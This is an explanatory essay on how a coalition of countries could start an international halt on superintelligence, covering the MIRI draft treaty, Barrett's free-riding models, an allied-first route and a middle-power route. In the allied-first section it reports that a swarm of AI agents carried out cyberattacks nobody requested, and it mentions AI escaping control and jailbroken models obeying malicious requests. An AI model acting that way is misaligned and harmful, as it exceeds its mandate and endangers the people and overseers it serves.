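# Starting an AI Halt with a Coalition of Allies and Widening It to the World

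## Starting a halt with some countries and adding the rest

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would be substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several AI companies say they intend to. Some researchers want governments to stop them, because nobody yet knows how to control such a system and a failure could kill everyone. In these proposals, a halt is a binding stop to work that advances AI towards superintelligence, while existing AI and narrower AI stay legal. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and that much wider use implies nothing about a halt.

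Few people expect some 200 states to agree to a halt at once, so some plans follow a coalition-first strategy. A few countries, the founders, halt together and then use offers or pressure to bring in the rest. Whether this works depends on who the founders are, what they can do to countries that stay out, and how much harm a single outsider can do.

### What a halt would forbid and allow

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a halt. Its main measure is compute, the computing that developers use to train or run AI. It measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed, and stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, named after the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

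| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors must approve and may monitor |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared sites under monitoring |

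The limits on training and on chips work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any private individual spends on chips. They need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, and at that pace a run of 10^24 would take around two years. Anyone who wanted to break the ban in reasonable time would have to gather far more chips, which is what inspectors would look for.

The draft sets the ceiling deliberately low. It would have forbidden training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the draft uses compute as a stand-in for capability and leaves a margin. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft also allows for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety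 evaluations, some of them above the ceiling if the treaty's technical body agrees.

A cap on compute would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 8×10^25 today. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. This is probably its most intrusive provision. The drafters call their numerical limits best guesses, and a year of progress has already made them looser than they were in November 2025.

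Proposals differ on who should go first. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21, in a treaty open to every state from the beginning. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China the first two seats on its governing council, with the expectation that other countries will follow.

### Why the order of joining matters

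A small group of countries can agree sooner than a large one. Baker (2024), writing in *International law and advanced AI* about binding AI rules in general rather than a halt, judged that a deal among a few states, such as the United States and its allies, would almost certainly be easier to reach than a global one. Speed has some value, since negotiators took more than ten years to get from the first UN discussions of nuclear supervision to the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

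Starting with only some countries makes a halt less legitimate. Countries that had no say in the rules may refuse to join later, and the harms of AI would affect them regardless. Baker proposes that the founders publicly commit to a global regime, let any state join on the same terms, and share the benefits of AI with those that do. He points to the 1990 chemical weapons accord between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included a pledge to work for a worldwide ban and led to the 1993 convention.

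The choice of founders also determines which AI projects stop first and what bargaining power the coalition has. The United States and its allies could halt first and use their power over chips and markets to bring in the rest. Middle powers, meaning countries with economic or technical strength that cannot compete at the AI frontier alone, could start without the United States or China and try to bring both in. Or the founders could include China from the start, as in the MIRI draft, so that no leading developer is left outside.

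These groups hold different assets. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the United States and China lead the world in AI capabilities by a substantial margin; the strongest models come from American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The United States and its partners have the advantage in chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The three largest economies are the United States, the European Union and China, so an allied coalition could close two of them to outsiders' AI products, while a middle-power coalition could close at most one.

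### Free-riding and the size of a coalition

A country that stays out of a halt may still benefit from it, which economists call free-riding. It is safer because other countries have stopped putting the whole world at risk, and it keeps the business they have given up.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how far free-riding limits pollution treaties. He started from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty on sovereign states. The treaty has to enforce itself, which means that no member can do better by leaving and no outsider can do better by joining.

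Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives a simple model of the problem. If z countries cooperate, each country that does not cooperate receives bz, and each one that does receives dz − c, where c is the cost of cooperating. Countries first decide whether to sign an agreement. The signatories then choose together what is best for the group, while each of the other countries chooses for itself.

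Let b and d both equal 1 and let c equal 2.5. Each country that halts then gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1 and loses 2.5. A country that halts alone ends up with −1.5, so none does. Two countries halting together would end up with −0.5 each, so they would agree not to halt. Three would end up with 0.5 each. If one of the three leaves, the other two also stop halting, because continuing would leave them with −0.5 each. The country that left then gets 0, which is less than the 0.5 it would get by staying.

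Adding a fourth member makes the coalition unstable. Each of the four gets 1.5, but if one leaves, the other three still find it worthwhile to halt. The one that left then gets 3, because it benefits from their restraint without halting itself.

| Countries halting | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves | The same, with a penalty of 1.5 on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 (the halt collapses) | 0 (nobody is left to impose it) |
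| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 7.5 |

The size of the stable coalition in this model is the smallest whole number above c/d, which is three here. If three of ten countries halt, the total benefit after costs is 22.5, compared with 75 if all ten halt.

If the cost rises to 9.5, all ten countries stay in the halt because it would end if any one left, but each gains only 0.5 from it. This illustrates Barrett's discouraging finding that agreements of this kind attract wide membership only when there is little to gain from them.

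Barrett also tested whether members who deal with each other year after year could do better by punishing a cheat. Suppose one of four members breaks the agreement for a year and then returns, and the others are meant to suspend their own halt for the following year while it makes amends. They would receive 1 each if they punished the cheat and 1.5 each if they forgave it, so they would forgive it, and the cheat knows this. With three members, the other two would receive 1 each by punishing and 0.5 each by forgiving. The threat is then credible, so the limit is again three members.

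The FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, extended Barrett's model so that countries choose how much to do as well as whether to join. With ten countries, a stable treaty again has three members, and it achieves about 12% of what full cooperation would. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable treaty can have anywhere from no members to every country, so the figure of three deserves less weight than the mechanism behind it. The countries in these models are also identical, whereas in AI a handful of states matter far more than the rest.

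### Making it costly to stay out

A member that leaves a coalition of more than three countries gains 1.5, because it saves its cost of 2.5 but loses the benefit of 1 that its own halt had brought it. A penalty of at least 1.5 on every outsider cancels that gain, so a coalition of any size above three then holds, assuming, as Barrett does, that a country joins when joining leaves it no worse off.

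The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, is a precedent. It restricts trade between members and non-members, and Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring free-riders. His 1997 paper, *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, which keeps it from taking effect until enough countries have joined. If the threat works, the sanctions don't have to be imposed. The MIRI draft also penalizes non-members, by allowing only members to own or operate chips that, without supervision, could lead to superintelligence.

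The ozone case was favourable, though. Barrett notes that the benefits of banning the chemicals were so much larger than the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no others did. The task was to win over poorer countries and keep production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

The example also simplifies by fixing the penalty at 1.5, however few countries impose it. In practice, a larger coalition can impose a larger penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that tying trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which countries want to do what enough others are doing. Suppose that each member's sanctions add 0.25 to an outsider's penalty. Three founders can then impose only 0.75, which is too little to make anyone join, while six can impose 1.5, which is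 enough to bring in everyone else. Fewer founders might be enough if they have large economies, which is one reason the choice of founders matters so much.

Members must also be willing to bear the cost of their own sanctions. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may be neither credible nor legitimate.

### When one outsider is enough

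So far we have assumed that each country's halt adds the same benefit, however many others take part. That is reasonable for pollution, and perhaps for some ordinary harms from AI, but it fits superintelligence badly. If one outsider can build a system that escapes human control, everyone else's restraint may only delay that outcome.

Economists call this kind of benefit a weakest-link good because it requires every capable party to do its part. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* contrasts the climate, which Monaco and Montenegro can hardly affect, with polio, which the world cannot eradicate unless every country takes part. Scher and colleagues see the halt as similar to polio, because even one country building superintelligence would be too many. They note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North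 Korea still built weapons.

Suppose five states are able to build superintelligence, and a halt benefits them only if all five join. If they all halt, each receives a benefit of 5, gives up 2.5 and ends up 2.5 better off. If even one continues, the benefit is 0 and each state that halted loses 2.5. A state that left the full halt would save its 2.5 but lose the benefit of 5, so no member can gain by free-riding on the others.

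But a world in which nobody halts is stable too. A state that halts while one of the others secretly continues makes a sacrifice for no benefit, so it will want to be more than 50% sure that all four others have stopped. If it thinks each of them is 80% likely to comply, independently of the rest, the chance that all four do is only 41%, and it should refuse. It would need about 84% confidence in each. The main problem becomes assurance, the confidence of each capable state that all the others will stop. Assurance is harder to achieve with each additional capable state.

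Much of the MIRI draft is meant to give states confidence that others will keep their promises. Members must declare their large chip clusters within 120 days, medium-sized training runs need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and members can request inspections of suspect sites at short notice. Control of the chip supply chain would also help by limiting the number of states whose promises matter.

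Experience with disease eradication suggests that a shared interest may not be enough to get countries to act. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) argued that, in theory, the smallpox campaign should not have suffered from free-riding. But some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease without help, and the money was hard to raise even though the benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. Barrett (2003) showed that in other cases coordination alone will fail and eradication will need strong international institutions.

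An AI halt would most likely fail in this way because governments disagree about the danger. The example of five states assumes that each would rather see a complete halt than build superintelligence itself. A government that trusts its engineers to control the system may prefer to build it. If that government values being the only builder at 4 and a full halt at 2.5, inspecting its rivals will not change its preference. A penalty of 1.5 would remove that preference, but the penalty would have to work on every such government, since one exception undoes the halt. Scher and colleagues expect states to sign once they understand the risk, but concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to do so.

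A minimum participation clause that named every capable state would delay the halt until all of them had joined, so the founders would not risk halting for nothing. A coalition-first strategy gives up that protection because its founders stop before the last capable state has agreed. Until that state joins, the halt only gains time, and how much depends on which countries are in the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

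## The case for starting with the United States and its allies

If the United States halted alone, Chinese developers could catch up partly by using chips that American and allied companies helped to make. An allied coalition could cut off much of that supply. Supporters argue that allied governments control the scarcest inputs to AI, trust one another more than they trust China, and could therefore agree sooner. Those governments could then use their lead to act more cautiously, and admit any country willing to accept the coalition's rules.

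Most people who make this case want democracies to stay ahead of China, not to halt AI development. Some of them want to use that lead to develop AI more slowly.

### Who wants a halt and who wants a lead

MIRI's draft treaty would stop work on superintelligence, and two other plans have the same aim. *A Narrow Path* (2024), written by Miotti and colleagues for the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year ban on superintelligence, first through national laws and then through an international system. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should limit compute to prevent AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once.

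*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a bargain led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems of the day, though the regulation would fall well short of a halt. They would share the benefits of safe systems with other countries and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

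Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, gave a fuller account of an allied coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate mandatory safety tests, and governments could block models that posed unacceptable risks. The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and admit other countries as they met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Amodei thinks stronger measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material, but he does not say what they would be.

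Anthropic's *2028* (2026) has the narrower aim of giving democracies a lead in AI, which the company hopes could reach 12 to 24 months. Anthropic asks the US government to close gaps in its export controls, stop Chinese developers from copying American models, and promote American AI abroad. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects the talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so these policies would also help its business.

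By September Amodei had concluded that AI development itself needed to slow down. He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

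*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, reports that Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he models on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. The columnist objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure from outside how fast an AI is improving itself.

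TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei considers a global pause unlikely. In the meantime, he would stop chip sales to China and penalize distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants limits on chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft.

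None of this is a halt, and Amodei argued against one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

| Proposal | Main aim | Who starts | What outsiders face |
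|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Halt | The United States, China and countries that control the chip supply | No advanced chips, trade restrictions, and escalating action against anyone building superintelligence |
| O'Keefe | Safety rules and shared benefits | The United States and its allies | Controls on the chip supply |
| Amodei, June | A lead for democracies, with safety testing | Aligned democracies | No advanced chips for adversaries; membership for countries that meet the standards |
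| Anthropic | A lead for democracies | The United States and its allies | Tighter controls on China, with talks about safety |
| Amodei, September | Slower development | AI companies, then democracies | Continued controls on China, with attempts at agreement |

MIRI wants a halt but would not start with the allies alone. O'Keefe, Amodei and Anthropic would start with the allies, but they do not propose a halt. The case for a halt that begins with only the allies therefore has to combine MIRI's arguments for halting with the others' arguments for starting with the allies.

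### Why the allies might go first

The allies' main asset is their position in the chip supply chain. Besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the chain includes the makers of high-bandwidth memory, a component that advanced AI chips need. According to MIRI, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate this market. China is trying to replace each link in the chain, but its progress is slow. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions.

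The United States cannot protect this advantage by itself. Some of the crucial companies are foreign, and so are some of the data centres where Chinese companies rent American chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two large Chinese technology companies, train their flagship models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not legally import. American export law covers the sale of chips but not access to them over the internet. A coalition could adopt a common rule on remote access, but the rule would help only if the countries hosting the data centres applied it.

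Allies would probably also agree faster. Baker judges that a deal among a few states is easier to reach than a global one, and this applies even more to countries that already cooperate on defence. Amodei expects democracies to be "naturally amenable" to joining, and each would keep full authority over its own affairs. *An Alliance Centered Approach to AI*, an earlier paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended joint export controls on chipmaking equipment and noted that the United States and its allies account for more than two-thirds of the world's research and development. However, a halt would demand much more of these governments than export controls do, so their record of cooperation is only weak evidence that they would agree to one.

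Trust among the founders could ease the problem of assurance. In the earlier example of five states that can build superintelligence, each needs to be more than 50% sure that all four others will stop, so being 80% sure of each one is not enough.

Now suppose that three of the five states are allies. They halt first and allow inspectors to confirm it. The fourth state then has to guess only what the fifth will do, and if it is 80% sure that the fifth will halt, it joins. Once four states have halted, the fifth gains 2.5 by joining them and nothing by staying out, so it joins too. A group of states that trust each other can therefore make the decision easier for states that don't trust any of the others.

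The founders take the risk in this sequence. Until both outsiders join, each founder loses 2.5 and gets no lasting protection. The sequence also fails if either outsider would rather be the only builder, because the founders' halt gives it that opportunity.

### Spending a lead on caution

A country that is well ahead in AI has room to slow down. Anthropic argues that in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A larger lead relieves some of that pressure. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to learn how to control their models. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the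 problem.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* asks democracies to slow down and also to keep their lead "as large as possible". The New Indian Express columnist sees an unresolved tension between those aims. They can be compatible if restrictions on China delay its developers more than the slowdown delays American ones, but that condition limits how cautious the allies can be. Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead constrains how far democracies can slow down (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

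The American lead over China may limit a slowdown less than it seems to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They copy outputs, reuse methods that American companies have tested, and pick up leaked ideas. If American companies held back their new models for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the gap might stay about the same. Restricting compute or the use of AI in AI research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

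These estimates concern a slowdown. Under a halt, the founders would stop advancing, and any developer that kept going would eventually pass them. The allies could delay that by withholding chips and ending the flow of new American models, but they could not count on preventing it.

Supporters of an allied lead also argue that China's developers take fewer precautions. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any results from safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Those tests measured misuse by people, which is little evidence of whether either country could control a superintelligence. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attacks that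 helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, is an American company.

### How an allied-first halt would proceed

A coalition that combined these ideas would begin with halts in its founding countries. Each would ban training above an agreed limit, move its large stocks of AI chips to declared sites, and let inspectors see how operators used them. The United States would have to be among the first, since its companies make the strongest models. Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies for a different purpose, but they could also help check that training above the limit had stopped.

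The founders would then turn their national rules into an agreement with common limits and shared inspections. MIRI recommends phasing in its proposed treaty, starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding binding commitments as verification improves. Allies might get through the early phases faster because they have less reason to suspect each other. They would still need inspections to catch any government that cheated and to give later members a system they could trust.

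The coalition would next set up shared controls, under which members would keep supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to each other but refuse them to countries outside. MIRI's version also covers people and knowledge. To stop laboratories from continuing the banned research abroad, members would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist it anywhere in the world. MIRI worries especially about researchers, because few people can advance frontier AI, and even a handful could do a lot for a programme outside the coalition. Its proposal would pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would also make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

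The coalition would be open to any country that accepted the rules. MIRI would let members use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial applications, and wealthier members would provide technical help and share the costs of monitoring. This support matters most to small countries, which have less money for inspections and more limited intelligence services. By joining later, they would also avoid the early period, when a few members must monitor many outsiders. Amodei's coalition offers more, including mutual defence and coordinated approval of medicines that AI helps to develop. A coalition that had halted AI development could share the benefits of existing AI, but it couldn't promise members the more powerful systems he expects.

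The last step is to penalize countries that stay out. They would lose access to advanced chips, and members could ban imports of their AI services. If a country with a large stock of chips still refused to join, MIRI proposes adding economic sanctions and visa bans. These penalties would need to be substantial from the start, since weak ones would not bring in enough countries to make stronger ones possible.

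MIRI proposes separate measures against anyone, member or not, who tries to build superintelligence. They would start with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks on the project, then to seizing or disabling its hardware. A member could leave the treaty only after spending 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters and other dangerous assets, and it could still face action afterward. A founding group of American allies would have to decide whether it was prepared to threaten China in this way, which is far more serious than threatening a small state.

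### How much a partial coalition can do

In response to the objection that countries outside the coalition would keep developing AI, MIRI argues that most of them wouldn't have the hardware. A country with few advanced chips could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time or run existing ones at a competitive price. Its chips would also wear out and become obsolete. The coalition could use its intelligence services, inspections and whistleblower reports to monitor the remaining large stocks of chips and look for secret projects.

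MIRI accepts that some danger would remain. Countries outside the coalition could keep improving chips and algorithms and eventually offset its advantage in compute, though MIRI expects this to take a country with little compute many years. Their companies could also undercut companies bound by the treaty, which would give businesses in both places a reason to lobby against joining. A government that thought it could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it might try.

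MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can respond to a state that pursues a forbidden technology. North Korea faced severe sanctions after leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other states repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. But North Korea still got nuclear weapons, and a halt on superintelligence would fail if even one country built it.

The more serious difficulty for an allied-first plan is that MIRI's partial coalition includes China. MIRI expects the United States and China to be among the founders and to pay for much of the early monitoring. It says that if both countries and their close allies joined, other countries would find it "virtually impossible" to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Its economic argument also relies on China, because most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

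If China stayed outside the coalition, it would be a rival with its own chip industry and some of the world's best AI researchers. It could also sell hardware to other outsiders, host researchers who wanted to continue their work, and soften allied sanctions. MIRI thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely not be enough, because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. Adding the allies would make it harder for China to catch up, but China would still be in second place.

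Supporters of the allied route can reply that the first coalition needs only enough time and bargaining power to bring China in, rather than the ability to contain it forever. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance, but it assumes that American companies keep advancing. After a halt, the lead would shrink as Chinese developers progressed, even if control over chips lasted longer. The coalition's offer to China would therefore carry the most weight at the start of the halt, which gives the founders a reason to prepare it before they stop development.

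## The case for starting with middle powers

An allied halt cannot begin until the US government agrees to stop the companies that lead the field. President Trump has called the alarm about AI a hoax. Before he met Xi Jinping in September 2026, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Some supporters of a halt would therefore start without the United States or China.

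The most developed plan of this kind comes from Conjecture, an AI safety company, and ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*. Members would accept limits and inspections like those that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI. Conjecture and ControlAI concentrate on the earlier question of how countries without frontier AI could get the superpowers to accept such limits.

### The Vassal's Wager

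The plan's premise comes from *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same group. It argues that once AI has automated most of AI research, whoever has the best AI will also improve it fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. The leader would eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no other country could resist it.

A race under those conditions can end in three ways: one superpower wins, developers lose control of their AI and humanity dies out or permanently loses power, or the superpower that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader.

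Middle powers have little influence over which of these happens. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers by withholding parts of the chip supply chain, but the group expects both superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the group considers this kind of deterrence very shaky. A nuclear threat needs a clear line and can't be scaled down to punish small violations, while AI research advances in small steps.

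The remaining option is to back one superpower and hope it wins, which the group calls the Vassal's Wager. For this to work, the superpower has to finish first, keep control of what it builds and avoid a devastating war. It also has to treat its ally well afterwards, when the ally would have no recourse against mistreatment.

Helping a patron win may do little for the ally's safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patron has a 50% chance of finishing first, and then an 80% chance of clearing each of the other three hurdles. The ally's chance of a good outcome is about 26%. If the ally's help raises the patron's chance of finishing first to 60%, the ally's chance of a good outcome rises only to about 31%.

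Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends a version of the wager anyway. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and the United States to become economically dominant, perhaps producing 99% of world GDP. It also thinks China could still win, so the United States needs help from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It advises them to give that help and bargain for access and protection in return. The weakness of this plan is that they would have to rely on the bargain after the United States no longer needed them.

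Analysts at Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, say the United Arab Emirates has successfully aligned itself with the United States. It used its money, energy and location to obtain American data centres and advanced models, and the analysts regard it as a valued partner rather than a vassal. The example fits a world in which AI remains one source of power among several, because the Emirates still has things that Washington wants, but it would no longer have them in the world that Conjecture and ControlAI fear. Both organisations concede that their predictions become much less certain if AI progress levels off before AI can automate its own research. A government that expects progress to level off that early has good reason to prefer an ordinary alliance.

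### Penalties fixed in advance

Members of the proposed agreement would begin by ending exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restricting imports of AI services from them. Conjecture and ControlAI cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents, since both limit trade in sensitive goods with non-members.

Further penalties would depend on what an outsider did. The agreement would define red lines for increasingly dangerous AI research and set a response to each. A country that crossed them would first face stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. A country that stayed out but did no dangerous research would lose some trade without facing the harsher measures.

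All the members would move up this ladder together. According to Conjecture and ControlAI, outsiders would then know beforehand which research would bring which penalty, and any retaliation would fall on the whole membership instead of on whichever government acted first. Sharing the retaliation matters a great deal to a country such as Canada, which could hardly sanction the United States alone.

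Members may not follow a written schedule of penalties. As in Barrett's model, they may prefer to forgive when punishing would cost them more. An embargo on the United States or China would be among the most expensive penalties any government had ever imposed. Committing to it in advance makes backing down more embarrassing, but governments would still have to order the embargo when the time came.

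The last step is to use force. Members would declare that extremely dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would allow them to claim a right of self-defence. Scher and colleagues also accept force as a last resort, but they expect the United States and China to be on the side using it, whereas a coalition of middle powers could be using it against those two countries.

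The legal claim to self-defence is weak. The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some lawyers extend this to attacks that are about to happen. Training an AI system is neither an armed attack nor preparation for an imminent one, unless one accepts that superintelligence would probably kill or subjugate people in other countries. Members can state this belief in a treaty, but the treaty cannot bind states that never signed it. The United States and China could also each veto Security Council approval.

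Most middle powers could not carry out a military threat against a superpower's data centres without risking a war they would lose. Sabotage is more plausible, and the military threat might still make a superpower hesitate. But it would also give the superpower a reason to move its AI projects into hardened or secret sites, where coalition members would find it harder to tell whether anyone had crossed a red line.

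### When the agreement would take effect

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could sign without imposing sanctions or provoking either superpower. Each new signature would show other governments that more countries were willing to join, and no country would bear the full burden while the group was still too small to matter. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment point out that there is no accepted list of middle powers, but the agreement doesn't need one because the threshold is based on size rather than status.

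The condition can be checked against the IMF's October 2025 estimates of GDP at market exchange rates and the UN's 2025 population projections. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia are an obvious founding group. They have about $35 trillion of the world's $117 trillion in output, but only about 760 million of its 8.2 billion people.

| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
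|---|---|---|---|
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same, with India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| The same, with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil instead of India | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India alone | 22% | 23% | Yes |

The rich democracies would be almost 900 million people short. India, with nearly 1.5 billion, could fill the gap alone. Without India, they would need four countries as large as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. With only the first three, the group would still be below 19%.

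This gives India something close to a veto. It could demand major concessions for signing, and a superpower that wanted to stop the agreement could focus its efforts on India. The population requirement strengthens the treaty's claim to legitimacy by bringing in more than rich countries, but also makes the coalition harder to start than the 20% figure suggests.

India also has reasons to hesitate. The Tribune reports that India has consistently argued against rules that would freeze the gap in AI capabilities between countries. A halt modelled on MIRI's draft could freeze that gap, because India could not train its own equivalents of the leading American and Chinese models. Its government would presumably want guaranteed access to existing models in return for joining.

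Size is also an imperfect measure of leverage. The European Union and India would satisfy the condition by themselves. That coalition would include ASML in the Netherlands but not Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's memory makers or Japan's equipment suppliers, so a superpower would keep more of its chip supply than if those countries had joined.

### Why a superpower might join

A middle-power coalition would stop very little frontier development when it began. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines AI middle powers as places that host no frontier developer. It includes France and Canada because their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, have not trained a model at the frontier. Such countries would give up much less by halting than the United States would, but their halt would hardly reduce the danger,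 so nearly all of the coalition's value would have to come from its effect on the superpowers.

Conjecture and ControlAI expect that effect to grow with membership. Each new member would put the countries still outside at a greater disadvantage, until a superpower sees that it could seriously damage its rival by joining. The last country outside would then face isolation from the rest of the world. Members would have about half of world GDP if China and India joined the founding group above, or about 60% if the United States and India joined instead.

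In the earlier example, a government values being the only builder of superintelligence at 4 and a full halt at 2.5. Suppose it gains nothing if its rival wins or if anyone loses control of the system. If it has a 50% chance of winning and staying in control, the expected value of racing is 2. If it joins the coalition, it stops its own work and gets 2.5 only if the coalition also stops the rival. Joining is therefore better than racing only if the government is more than 80% sure that the coalition will stop the rival.

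| Chance of winning the race and staying in control | Confidence needed that the rival will stop | The same, with a penalty of 0.5 for staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 75% | Joining never pays | Joining is at best no worse |

The superpower that expects to lose the AI race should join first, and the coalition's penalties make that easier. At present this would probably be China, whose developers are several months behind those in the US.

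The remaining superpower is harder to win over, because its rival has just left the race. If the United States had been racing only because it feared China, it could now stop safely, but if it wanted superintelligence for its own sake, it would now have less competition. A government that was 80% confident in its engineers would expect a payoff of 3.2 from continuing, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.7 to make a full halt more attractive. The argument that rivalry will push both superpowers into the coalition is therefore strong for the one that is behind, but for the one that is ahead it depends on why that country is racing.

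Conjecture and ControlAI warn that economic isolation may fail if it starts too late, because a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. In the table, this is a government whose estimate of its chances has risen to 75% or more. A critic suggested that this might already describe a government that expected superintelligence in two to five years. One of the plan's authors found the worry reasonable, but hoped that harsh economic measures would at least slow the superpowers down and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. So unless enough countries join soon, the plan is much less peaceful than its first stage suggests.

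### What governments have signed so far

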